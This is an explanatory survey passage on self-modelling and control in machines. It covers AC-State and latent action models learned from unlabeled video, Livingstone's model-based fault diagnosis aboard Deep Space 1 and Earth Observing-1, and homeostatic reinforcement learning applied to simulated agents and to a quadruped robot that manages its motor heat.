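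An inverse model seems like a natural way to learn s, because the television doesn't help to predict the agent's action, but a model that looks only one step ahead can miss part of s. Suppose a robot in a corridor with six positions can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its encoder gives the positions, from left to right, the codes A, B, C, A, B, C. Moving right always changes A to B, B to C or C to A, and moving left does the reverse. The code stays at A only when the robot bumps into the left wall, and at C only when it bumps into the right wall. Two consecutive codes therefore always reveal the action, and the one-step inverse model is perfect with only three codes. Training doesn't push the encoder to distinguish position 1 from position 4, although the robot can move left only from position 4.

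The problem appears over two steps. From position 2, moving left twice ends at position 1, because the wall stops the second step, and moving right twice ends at position 4. If the model has to infer the first action, the answer is "left" in one case and "right" in the other. It can't answer both correctly while positions 1 and 4 share the code A.

Lamb and colleagues' algorithm, AC-State, does this for many distances at once. For an encoder f and a randomly chosen number of steps k, it minimizes

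loss = −ln P(first action | f(image now), f(image k steps later), k)

Among encoders with equally low loss, the method selects the one with the fewest codes. Without this rule, an encoder that kept the entire image would also minimize the loss.

Lamb and colleagues proved that AC-State finds exactly the controllable state, given enough data and several assumptions. The controllable state must have finitely many values, and actions must have predictable effects on it. While collecting data, the agent must visit every state and must not let the background influence its choices. It must also be able to get from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps, and k must range at least that far. They acknowledge that this reachability assumption rules out a robot that gets permanently stuck or damaged, so the proof doesn't cover a robot that loses a leg.

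AC-State was tested on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and people walking past. From six hours of data, it learned codes that matched the nine positions exactly. A one-step inverse model merged three of the positions, as the theory predicts. In another test, nine identical agents moved at random in nine mazes shown side by side, and AC-State was given the actions of only one of them. With 3,000 samples, it learned that agent's position almost perfectly and ignored the other eight. Since the agents looked the same, the record of actions must have made the difference.

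*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) shows that AC-State can still merge states that it should separate. The loss compares two states only if the agent can reach both from the same starting point in the same number of steps. On a checkerboard where every action moves a piece by one square, the piece can't reach both a black square and a white one in the same number of steps, so the loss can leave them merged. The paper adds a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. This prediction fails when merged states have different futures.

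More recent systems often don't meet the conditions of these proofs. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) uses a one-step inverse model with continuous states and actions and no limit on the number of codes, and it lists these as differences from AC-State's assumptions. Real robots need continuous states, so AC-State's guarantee is mainly useful for explaining which parts of the state a one-step model can lose.

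### Actions that nobody recorded

All of these methods need a record of the agent's own actions. Most video doesn't come with one, since a recording of someone cooking contains no list of motor commands. Latent action models try to infer the missing actions. Schmidt and Jiang (2023), in *Learning to Act without Actions*, described an influential version, LAPO (Latent Action Policies), which trains two networks together:

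1. An inverse model receives a frame and the next frame, and outputs a short code, the latent action.
2. A forward model receives the first frame and the code, and predicts the next frame.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the predicted frame and the real one.

Training uses no action labels. If the code were as large as a frame, the inverse model could copy the next frame into it. LAPO prevents this by making the inverse model choose from a limited list of codes. Since the forward model already has the current frame, a narrow code is best used to transmit what changed. In a video where a single dot moves left, moves right or stays still, three codes are enough, and training will assign one to each movement. The codes then match the actions, but the video doesn't determine which code stands for which joystick position.

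Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, which have randomly generated levels, using about 8 million frames of expert play. When they plotted the codes, most games showed clusters that matched the true actions. They then trained a policy to predict, from each frame, the code of the expert's next move. After 4 million frames of practice with the real controls, this policy matched the expert's average performance and beat the expert in 9 of the 16 games. A policy trained from scratch reached 44% of the expert's level after the same amount of practice. Without any practice, LAPO's policy could match the one trained from scratch by using fewer than 256 labeled examples to translate the codes into joystick actions.

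The clusters were more fragmented in games that show only the part of the level around the player. As the player moves, new scenery comes into view that the forward model can't predict, so the inverse model puts information about the scenery into the code along with the action.

### Genie and LAPA

In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used the same idea to build a playable world model. They filtered 55 million clips of two-dimensional platform games down to 30,000 hours of video, and allowed the model only eight latent actions, few enough for a person to use as buttons. The player supplies a starting image and presses a button, and the model generates the next frame. Nobody chose what the buttons do, but each one has a consistent effect in different images. Bruce and colleagues compare working out these effects to learning the buttons on a new controller.

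They also checked that the codes are useful for imitation. Their model assigned codes to expert play in CoinRun, a game that was almost certainly not in its training data, and a policy learned to predict those codes. With 200 labeled examples to translate codes into actions, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. The 2024 model ran at only about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames.

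Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, applied latent actions to robots. Their method, LAPA, trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model first learns to predict latent actions inferred from video. The team then replaces the part of the network that outputs latent actions with one that outputs real robot movements, and continues training on a small set of recordings with action labels.

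In one simulated test, a robot pushes blocks around a tabletop. The models were pretrained on 181,000 recordings without using their action labels, then trained on 1,000 labeled ones. The table compares LAPA with three alternatives. In one, an inverse model learns from the 1,000 labeled recordings and then labels the rest. The last row uses true action labels throughout. In the final column, the pretraining data came from real robots instead of the simulator.

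| Pretraining | Success, familiar tasks | Success, new objects or combinations | Success on familiar tasks after pretraining on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| Labels from an inverse model | 44.0% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| LAPA | 62.0% | 49.6% | 33.6% |
| True action labels | 77.0% | 58.8% | 64.8% |

Latent actions recovered most of the benefit of real labels when the pretraining videos showed the same robot and table. The gain after pretraining on real robots is less certain, because the standard errors are around 10 points. LAPA also had less of an advantage when there were more labels. With 7,000 labeled recordings, the inverse model's labels did about as well as LAPA's latent actions on familiar tasks and somewhat better on new ones.

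On a real robot arm, LAPA beat OpenVLA, a model pretrained on 970,000 demonstrations with action labels, by about 6%. A version that Ye and colleagues pretrained only on videos of people handling objects did better than models pretrained on one of the largest open collections of robot data. The codes for these videos captured camera movement as well as object movement. Ye and colleagues suggest this could help with tasks such as navigation, but it also means the codes contain more than the person's actions.

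Many systems have followed. According to the survey *From Video to Control* (2026), Moto trains its policy to predict whole sequences of codes, but the finished robot outputs ordinary movements directly, as with LAPA. Both systems use latent actions only during training.

Newer work often starts from networks that have already learned how scenes evolve. *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026) builds both the inverse model and the forward model from the same pretrained video generator. *DreamX* (2026) extracts latent actions from a video generator's internal representations, on the grounds that a single pair of frames contains too little information to show which thing moved and how. *RepWAM* (2026) infers its codes from changes in the features of a pretrained image network instead of changes in pixels.

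*ReLAP* (2026) tries to limit the growth of errors over long predictions by training its latent actions on sequences in which the model's earlier predictions become the input for later ones. A latent action is then useful only if it still works after several steps.

### When something else moves

The argument that a narrow code will carry the action assumes that the action causes most of the change in the video. Suppose a video contains two dots. At each step, the agent moves its dot one unit left or right, and an unrelated dot jumps three units left or right at random. The code can take only two values. If it records the agent's movement, the prediction for the other dot will be off by three units, for a squared error of 9. If it records the other dot's movement, the prediction for the agent's dot will be off by one unit, for a squared error of 1. Training favors the second code, which contains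 nothing about the agent. A code with four values could describe both dots, but nothing would mark which part of it is the action.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) proves a version of this result for linear models, which learn the changes with the largest variance, whether the agent or something else causes them. In its simulations, a model learned the agent's effect first when the background varied half as strongly, but learned the background first when it varied twice as strongly. In the second case, no code size kept the background out.

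Real footage has many sources of change unrelated to the agent's actions. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a clip in which the agent's only action is a push, but the camera and background also move. A code can encode all of this change and reproduce the clip well. The survey concludes that accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that a code captures what the agent controls.

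Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain why this happens even when the code is large enough to represent the action. The forward model has to predict the next frame, including its background, but only the inverse model receives that frame, so any new information about the background has to pass through the code. They proved that for linear models with a sufficiently varied background, no code that minimizes the prediction error can be independent of the next frame's background.

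They also tested LAPA's codes directly, using robot videos in which software had replaced the robot with a different one making the same movements. They gave the inverse model a frame with the original robot followed by a frame with the replacement. If the code described only the movement, the forward model, starting from the original robot, would predict the original robot in its new position. Instead, its prediction looked like the replacement. The squared error against the original robot's next frame was more than five times as high as in normal use, while the error against the replacement's next frame was only about one and a half times as high.

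The test shows that the codes can carry a robot's appearance, but it doesn't measure how much of it they carry in ordinary footage, because no real video contains a robot that changes into another one between two frames. Unusually, Lee and colleagues count the robot's appearance as part of the exogenous state, along with the background, because the same action can move many different bodies.

### A few real labels

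Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, measured how much moving backgrounds harm latent action learning. They recorded 5,000 runs of each of four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid, in scenes with videos playing in the background, a shaking camera and changing body colors. They compared LAPO with behavior cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions.

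LAPO did worse than behavior cloning trained on only the few labeled runs, so its training on thousands of unlabeled runs had not helped. Nikulin and colleagues modified it to create LAOM, which looks up to ten steps ahead, as AC-State does, and predicts a compressed representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. LAOM also no longer picks its codes from a limited list, and each code can have 8,192 numbers instead of 128. These changes made the true actions eight times easier to recover from the codes and doubled performance, but LAOM still did only slightly better than behavior cloning on the labeled runs.

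The wider code goes against the original reasoning for a narrow one, which was to keep the inverse model from copying whole frames. Nikulin and colleagues found no sign of such copying. They argue that when the background is busy, a narrow code may even make the model more likely to record the background instead of the action, because the background accounts for more of the change between frames. A wide code has room for the action as well, but a policy then has to learn to predict everything in the code.

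Using the labels earlier helped most. LAPO uses its labeled examples only at the end, to translate codes into actions. Nikulin and colleagues used the same labels while the codes were forming, by training a linear function to recover the true action from the code. With labels for about 2.5% of the runs, performance rose 4.2-fold on average, to 0.44, where 1 is the performance of behavior cloning with every label. Labels also made smaller codes workable. Cutting the codes from 8,192 numbers to 64 lowered performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without them.

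Later work mostly agrees that action labels help, and *LAFP* (2026) reports that studies consistently find large gains from labeling around 10% of the data. It also describes substitutes, such as LAOF, which uses the measured motion of pixels where labels are extremely scarce, and UniVLA, which uses written instructions to focus the codes on the task. Lee and colleagues explain that labels work because changing the code when only the background changes doesn't help predict the action, so training pushes the code to stay the same. They also find that an image network that responds less to the background puts less of it into the code.

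*Reconstructing Is Not Acting* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective, which doesn't specify which changes should go into the code. *GeoLAM* (2026) still learns its codes without labels. It uses only videos of people at that stage, with no robot footage or hand tracking, and adds labeled robot demonstrations afterward.

In theory, knowing who is acting in each video can also replace most action labels. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) assumes that different people choose differently in the same situation, but that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. If their choices vary enough, the unlabeled videos determine the actions and their effects, but not the actions' names. A small number of labels can then supply the names.

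The opposite case is a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) points out that the next frame can then be predicted from the current one alone, so the forward model can ignore the code and the code can be anything. The data contains no evidence about other actions in that situation.

### Whose actions the code describes

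The program in Lamb and colleagues' nine mazes could identify its own agent because it had a record of that agent's actions. Without the record, nothing in the video distinguishes that agent from the other eight. If each agent has four possible moves, a latent action for the whole picture would need 4⁹ = 262,144 values to describe what happened, and none of those values would describe one agent alone.

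Most videos are easier because one person or avatar causes most of the change. A latent action model trained on them learns what that person does and what follows. Because it describes whoever was acting in the video, it is a model of control but not yet a self-model. In Gold and Scassellati's program, Nico learned how its own arm moved and then assumed that other agents worked the same way. Latent action models go in the other direction, starting from the movements of others.

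In the translation step, labeled data links the codes to the learner's motors, so the codes come to represent its own actions. This can take very little data if the learner has the same body as the demonstrator. LAPO needed only a few hundred labeled examples because the expert and the new policy played the same game with the same avatar.

Learning from videos of a different body is harder. Nikulin and colleagues trained their model on three of the four simulated bodies, used the fourth for the labeled runs, and kept the moving backgrounds. Using labels early still helped, but the result was no better than behavior cloning on the labeled runs alone, so the videos of the other three bodies added no benefit. LAPA did benefit from videos of human hands, but its vision-language-action model learned much more than codes from them, and the team then retrained most of that model on labeled robot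 data. LAPA's success therefore doesn't show that the codes themselves carry over from a hand to a gripper.

The codes also leave out whatever the camera can't see. Schmidt and Jiang note that if an action has a delayed effect, the code appears when the effect does, so a policy that imitates the codes models visible effects instead of the actions that caused them. A person who tightens their grip on a jar without moving it produces no change between frames, and a robot that learned only from such videos would have no latent action for squeezing.

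## Spacecraft that diagnose their own faults

Engineers know every valve and switch in a spacecraft they build, so they can tell its software which parts the craft has and what they do. The software still has to work out which parts have failed, often from a few odd sensor readings. In May 1999, NASA tested a program that did this, called Livingstone, aboard Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to try out new technology. Livingstone was part of Remote Agent, a larger system that also planned the probe's activities and carried them out. Livingstone's self-model covered the state of the probe's switches, valves, sensors and engine.

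### Parts that can't all be working

Livingstone uses model-based diagnosis, a method that de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, applied to electronic circuits. The program predicts sensor readings from a description of how the parts connect and a rule for how each part behaves when it works. If a reading doesn't match, the program collects the parts whose normal behavior the prediction depended on. These parts can't all be working, and de Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict.

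Suppose fuel flows from a tank through valve 1 and then valve 2 to an engine, and a sensor measures the pressure in the pipe between the valves. The program commands both valves to open, but there is no thrust. For simplicity, we assume that the tank and engine work and the thrust reading is correct. If both valves worked, there would be thrust, so valve 1 and valve 2 form a conflict.

The pressure sensor reads normal. If it works, fuel has reached valve 2, and if valve 2 also works, the fuel should have reached the engine. So valve 2 and the sensor form another conflict.

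An explanation has to include at least one part from every conflict. Valve 2 is in both conflicts, so a fault in valve 2 is enough. If valve 2 is fine, then valve 1 and the sensor must both have failed. A failed sensor alone isn't enough, because it doesn't stop the fuel. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) proved that, in general, the possible diagnoses are exactly the sets of parts that share a part with every conflict and would stop doing so if any part were removed.

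To rank the candidates, the program needs to know how often each part fails. Say that a valve sticks shut with probability 0.001 and the sensor fails with probability 0.01, after which it can show any reading:

| Faulty parts | Predicted thrust | Predicted pressure reading | Fits the readings? | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Normal | No | 0.988 |
| Sensor | Yes | Any | No | 0.01 |
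| Valve 1 | No | Zero | No | 0.00099 |
| Valve 2 | No | Normal | Yes | 0.00099 |
| Valves 1 and 2 | No | Zero | No | 0.000001 |
| Valve 1 and sensor | No | Any | Yes | 0.00001 |
| Valve 2 and sensor | No | Any | Yes | 0.00001 |
| All three | No | Any | Yes | 0.00000001 |

The sensor is ten times as likely to fail as valve 2, but the readings make sense without a stuck valve 2 only if valve 1 has stuck as well. A stuck valve 2 is therefore 99 times as likely as the combination of valve 1 and the sensor. The full calculation also counts how well each candidate predicts the readings:

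P(candidate | readings) ∝ P(readings | candidate) × P(candidate)

A stuck valve 2 guarantees a normal pressure reading. If a failed sensor were equally likely to read zero, low, normal or high, it would read normal only a quarter of the time, and the lead would grow to about 400 to 1. A less reliable sensor would be unlikely to change this ranking, but the 99-to-1 lead would disappear if valve 1 stuck about 100 times as often as valve 2.

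If the engine could fail too, a dead engine would explain the readings just as well as a stuck valve 2. The program could rank the two only by their prior probabilities until it made another test. De Kleer and Williams had their program choose such tests, much as the starfish robot's program chose its next movement. Their example is a circuit of three multipliers and two adders in which one output reads 10 instead of 12. Two of the possible explanations involve only one broken part, either a multiplier or the adder it feeds, so the program should measure the wire between them.

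### How Livingstone tracks a spacecraft

Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, turned this kind of reasoning into a program that follows a machine over time. Livingstone describes each part by a short list of modes. A power switch on Deep Space 1, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, among others. Each change of mode has a probability, and faults have low ones. The program then works in a cycle:

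1. The executive, the part of Remote Agent that carries out plans, sends a command. Livingstone reads it and predicts the next mode of every part.
2. Monitoring software sorts the sensor values into coarse categories, such as low, nominal and high.
3. If these don't match the prediction, Livingstone tries other combinations of modes, starting with the likeliest. Each combination that fails reveals a conflict, and the program skips all others that contain the same conflict.
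4. Livingstone reports the likeliest modes. If the executive asks for a repair, Livingstone searches the same model for the cheapest command that would restore what the plan requires.

Skipping combinations of modes makes the search practical. Williams and Nayak tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft based on the Saturn probe Cassini, with 80 parts and an average of 3.5 modes each. These parts can combine in up to about 10⁴³ ways. In seven failure scenarios, the program checked 4 to 16 combinations and took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds to reach a diagnosis.

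Most parts also have a mode called "unknown", which fits any reading. *Remote Agent Experiment*, the flight team's report (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), explains that this lets Livingstone infer that a part has failed even if nobody foresaw how. When the one-joint arm's angle sensor slipped, the arm's program had no such option.

### Four simulated faults

The model for Deep Space 1 had 57 components, including 12 power switches, 12 sensors that reported the switches' positions, and 8 thruster valves. The team left out failures of the main power lines because it considered them too unlikely and too catastrophic to be worth diagnosing.

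The team couldn't count on a real fault occurring during a test of a few days, so it simulated faults by feeding false readings to the software. The planner scheduled the scripts that fed in these readings, but its model didn't include their effects.

The first run began on Monday, May 17. When Remote Agent tried to turn off the camera, the readings showed the switch still on. The system was designed to retry a switch several times before treating it as permanently stuck. The planner then produced a new plan that left the camera on.

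A second run on Friday included three more simulated faults. In a trade-press report, McHale compares one of the problems to an engine warning light, which can come on because of a fault in the engine or in the sensor, and says that Remote Agent correctly told the two apart. The last fault was a thruster stuck off. In the scenario the team designed for this fault, Livingstone infers from the probe's drift in orientation that one of two valves has stuck shut. It can't determine which one, but the same change of control mode compensates for either.

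These tests show that the reasoning worked in flight on faults the engineers had modeled. They give little evidence of how it would handle real faults, whose readings might be messier than the false ones.

### The program that stopped

At around 7 a.m. on the Tuesday between the two runs, the ground team saw that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as planned. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although the probe and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy. After collecting information about the problem, the team ended the run with an estimated 70% of the objectives met.

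Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the cause. Two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, were sending each other signals. One of them repeated these steps:

1. Check a counter to see whether a new signal has arrived.
2. If not, sleep until one does.
3. Send a signal to the other thread.

If a signal arrives between steps 1 and 2, the thread misses it and goes to sleep anyway. The two threads then wait for signals from each other, and neither can continue. This is called a deadlock, and programmers can prevent it here by making steps 1 and 2 a single step that nothing can interrupt. The error requires such exact timing that it had not occurred once in thousands of chances on the ground.

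Livingstone had no mismatch to detect, because it predicts readings from the commands that the executive sends, and the executive had not sent the command to stop the engine. The model correctly predicted that the engine was running, and it had every valve and switch in the right mode. It did not include the executive's threads or Livingstone itself.

Remote Agent did model one aspect of its own operation, the time its planner needed. The planner set aside time for its next round of planning, which took between 50 and 90 minutes. But Remote Agent did not represent the planner as a program that could freeze. If Remote Agent failed, either the ground team or the probe's ordinary software could shut it down with a single command.

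Two years earlier, Havelund's group at NASA Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error elsewhere in the executive. The group used a model checker, a program that tries every order in which threads can take their steps, whereas a test run tries only one. Building a small enough model of the code took about 12 person-weeks, and the check found five errors. The group didn't check everything because it was evaluating the method, not approving the software, and the code that later failed in flight hadn't been written yet.

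After the deadlock, the group tested whether it could find the error without being told where it was. It began reading the executive's source code on Friday afternoon, and by Sunday morning it had modeled a suspicious fragment and found the deadlock with the model checker. Some members had recognized the pattern from 1997, so the speed came partly from experience and partly from the tool. The group's model covered a part of the machine that Livingstone's model left out, but people had built it by hand, on the ground, and it described only one small piece of code.

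The flight team found the cause by Tuesday afternoon. Overnight, it built and tested a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives. The team also wrote a fix, but the project decided not to send it because it hadn't been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours.

Friday's run avoided the deadlock but had another software problem. A message about the ion engine was lost on its way to Remote Agent, for reasons the team never determined, and the system's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error was harmless. Livingstone's model allowed for faulty sensors and data terminals but did not include the software that passed readings along. Resending each reading at regular intervals would have fixed the estimate. The team had known of this weakness but left it alone because the experiment was short.

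*Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a statement from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, has an accurate title. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities such as replanning after a simulated fault. Two unplanned problems also occurred, both in software, and Livingstone diagnosed neither.

### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

In 2004, NASA installed a new version, Livingstone 2, on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. According to *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, the program worked with an onboard planner, predicted the effects of each command, and compared readings with its predictions to isolate faults. It monitored the satellite's scientific instruments and imaging sequence. It could also revise a diagnosis when new readings arrived.

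According to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004), the one-year project cost more than $500,000. Remote Agent had cost $8 million, counting its early prototypes. The two figures cover very different amounts of work, but the gap illustrates an advantage of reusing the same reasoning program on each spacecraft, since engineers only have to write a new model.

The tests again used simulated faults. The next step, Nextgov reported, was to run the software for at least a week to see whether it would catch real ones. *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* later described the software's performance in continuing operation as "flawless", but all the detected abnormalities it lists were simulated. A long run without false alarms is useful evidence, because operators soon ignore a program that reports nonexistent faults, but it doesn't show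 how many real faults the program would miss.

Only a small fraction of space missions have carried significant autonomy software, according to Chien (2022), who surveyed how engineers have tested it.

### Written models and learned detectors

Reiter contrasted diagnosis from a machine's design with diagnosis from experience, which relies on rules such as "when this symptom appears, that part is to blame 90% of the time". Learned detectors, such as Stewart-Height and colleagues' detector for a four-legged robot's damaged leg, are a modern form of diagnosis from experience that uses training data instead of an expert's memory.

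With a hand-written model, a program can identify a faulty part and its mode, such as "valve 2, stuck closed", and use the same model to look for a way around the fault. It can also diagnose combinations of faults that have never happened, because it works out their effects from how each part behaves. This suits one-of-a-kind probes, which have no history of failures to learn from. Livingstone's coarse categories also make the model easy to maintain. Bernard and colleagues found that most of Remote Agent's models stayed valid as the team learned more about the hardware.

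The same coarseness hides small faults. If a valve opens only most of the way and the pressure still counts as nominal, the program detects no mismatch. An engineer also has to write down every part and connection, and the program can't trace a fault to something that isn't in the model. The "unknown" mode helps only with unforeseen faults in parts the model includes.

A learned detector can pick up patterns too subtle or complicated to write as rules, such as how a damaged leg changes the motion of the other three. But it can identify only the kinds of faults that its training labels distinguish. A detector trained to identify a damaged leg has no output for a weak battery, and it may report a damaged leg if the battery changes the robot's movements in a similar way.

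Training data for rare faults usually has to come from simulation or deliberate damage, so engineers still decide which faults the detector is trained on. The program for Avtges and colleagues' soft wrist could adapt to tubes mended with glue by blending the kinds of damage it had learned, but it couldn't report that a tube had been glued.

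## Agents that regulate their own internal variables

Livingstone tracked a probe's condition so that the probe could carry out a plan whose goals people had chosen. An animal's condition sets many of its goals directly. A hungry rat will work for food, but the same food is worth little to it after a large meal. Most reinforcement learning doesn't capture this, because a designer fixes the reward in advance, as Wu and colleagues did when they rewarded their robot for standing upright.

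Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed calculating the reward from the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process that keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits.

### Reward as a fall in drive

The agent has one or more internal quantities, such as energy and temperature. Each has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the levels are from their set points:

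D = (sum over all quantities of |set point − level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply the drive rises. When an action changes the levels, the reward is the fall in drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose energy is the only internal variable, its set point is 100, and n and m are both 1, so the drive is the distance between the energy level and the set point. At level 80, the drive is 20. A meal worth 10 raises the level to 90 and cuts the drive to 10, so the reward is 10. At level 95, the same meal raises the level to 105 and leaves the drive at 5, so the reward is 0. At level 100, the meal raises the drive from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10.

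### Why the agent has to discount

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also stays as close to its set points as possible. The proof needs discounting, which means that the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. If D₀ is the drive now and D₁ is the drive one step later,

total reward = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

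Every drive after D₀ appears twice, first with a minus sign and then with a plus sign and an extra factor γ. Collecting the terms gives

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing total reward is the same as minimizing the discounted sum of drives. The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, but the algebra also works for a path that never ends, as long as the drive stays bounded.

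With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent at level 80 that eats a meal worth 10 in each of the next two steps collects a total reward of 10 + 9 = 19. If it waits one step first, it collects 0 + 9 + 8.1 = 17.1. With γ = 1, it collects 20 either way, and it would also collect 20 if it starved down to level 10 before recovering to 100, because later gains cancel the losses. Without discounting, the agent therefore has no reason to avoid starving for a while.

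Referees of Keramati and Gutkin's paper, whose reports *eLife* published, objected that the theorem follows almost directly from defining reward as a fall in drive. That is fair, and the theorem is best read as a check that the definition works as intended. The referees also objected that people and animals may discount the future simply because it is uncertain, and Keramati and Gutkin withdrew their claim to have the only explanation for discounting.

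A referee also objected that an animal can't take a path through a body temperature of 45 °C, because it wouldn't recover. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that began with no knowledge and moved one unit at a time. Of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, none went more than 61 units from it in 1,500 steps. But the simulation had no fatal level, and if a distance of 60 units had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

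### What the model reproduces in animals

The model reproduces several of the animal findings only when n is larger than m. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single quantity is the square of the gap. The meal that adds 10 units then gives a reward of 400 − 100 = 300 at level 80 and 2,500 − 1,600 = 900 at level 50, and experiments show that hungrier rats work harder for food. A second need reduces the reward. If the agent at level 80 is also 30 units short of water, the reward for the meal falls to about 79, which fits evidence that calcium-deprived animals have less appetite for phosphorus. The agent also avoids risk, because a certain meal of 10 units gives a reward of 300, while an even chance of 20 units or nothing gives 200 on average.

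The model can also explain why animals act before an internal variable deviates. Ethanol lowers body temperature. When a distinctive cue came before each daily injection, the drop in the animals' temperature got smaller over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue but no ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, which showed that they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up early reduces the total deviation.

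That simulation is cruder than the animals' behavior because each agent could only make the full response or none. *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis* criticizes earlier models because they do not adjust gradually from trial to trial or properly account for how the response fades. Its model reproduces gradual tolerance and the quick relearning that follows.

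Food that goes straight into the stomach reduces the need for food but is not always rewarding. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered by tube into the stomach. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin assume that the brain calculates reward from taste, which it uses to estimate how food will affect the body. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because its taste produces a wrong estimate. An artificial agent that gets its reward from a sensor has the same weakness, because an action that changes only the sensor reading is rewarded as much as one that changes the body.

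Overeating is harder for the theory to explain. The paper adds a bonus for very tasty food, which reproduces the behavior but explains little, since the bonus has nothing to do with need. The paper says that the theory doesn't cover rewards that aren't tied to a regulated quantity, such as company or novelty, and that parents who sacrifice themselves for their young contradict it. The theory also doesn't account for people treating risk differently when they stand to gain than when they stand to lose.

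### Simulated bodies that have to eat

The theory defines a reward for any body with measurable internal quantities, so researchers have used it to train artificial agents with deep neural networks. Yoshida (2018) trained simulated agents, some with visual input, to eat food, avoid poison and keep their internal variables stable. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to agents that control their own joints and compared several ways of turning internal state into reward. Rewarding reductions in drive worked best.

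These agents get no reward for moving. According to the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), whole-body motion develops as a side effect, because an agent has to reach food to get back to its set point. The simulated agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) learned to keep two resources near their set points in an unfamiliar environment while its muscles tired and it needed sleep. Yoshida (2025) gave the agent's network recurrent connections, which act as a memory, and the agent learned to explore.

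The review also reports that the method works on a real robot. An older approach, used in social robots, which are built to interact with people, gives the robot a list of needs and rewards it for its overall well-being. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* explains that a need affects behavior only when its drive passes an activation level.

### A robot that keeps its motors cool

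Motor heat is a real internal variable for a walking robot. If a motor gets too hot, protective software cuts its power. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, trained a policy for the Unitree A1, the same type of robot that learned to walk with DayDreamer. The policy reads the temperatures of all 12 motors, and training penalizes it when a motor breaks the rule

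heating rate ≤ k × (60 °C − temperature)

where k is a positive constant. A motor may warm quickly when it is well below 60 °C, has to stop warming at 60 °C, and has to cool above that. The rule limits the rate and not the temperature itself because a training run lasts only 20 seconds. A motor can't cool much in that time, so a penalty on temperature would mostly reflect how hot the motor happened to be at the start. Keramati and Gutkin's reward likewise depends on the change in the agent's condition, but Qian and colleagues' rule has an upper limit in place of a set point, so a cold motor is never a problem.

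With a 3 kg load on flat ground, a policy trained without the temperature penalty overheated the front-left knee motor and stopped after about 7 minutes. The policy trained with the penalty walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery ran out. In simulation, this policy made the robot stand taller and take quicker steps, so its motors needed less torque to hold up the same weight.

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, from the same laboratory, found that a single policy of this kind walks cautiously even when its motors are cool. They kept an ordinary walking policy unchanged and trained a second one to add small corrections to its commands. The penalty on the second policy is the motors' heating rate times a weight, which the paper describes as near zero for cool motors and rising exponentially above about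 50 °C. (The printed formula keeps the weight constant below 60 °C, which is probably a misprint.)

On a 650 m outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs, the robot finished in about 13 minutes with its motors below 50 °C. With the ordinary policy alone, a motor overheated after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along the route. With a single temperature-aware policy, the robot fell on the way down the stairs. The paper seems to report only one walk per policy, but the simulations are consistent with these results.

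In simulations where the motors started at 58 °C, they overheated in about 70% of trials on stairs and slopes under the ordinary policy, and in less than 10% with the corrections. But the corrected robot left its planned path in about 70% of the trials on stairs and 45% of those on slopes. It turned away from the climb, which kept the motors from heating further.

### Sensing, predicting and depending

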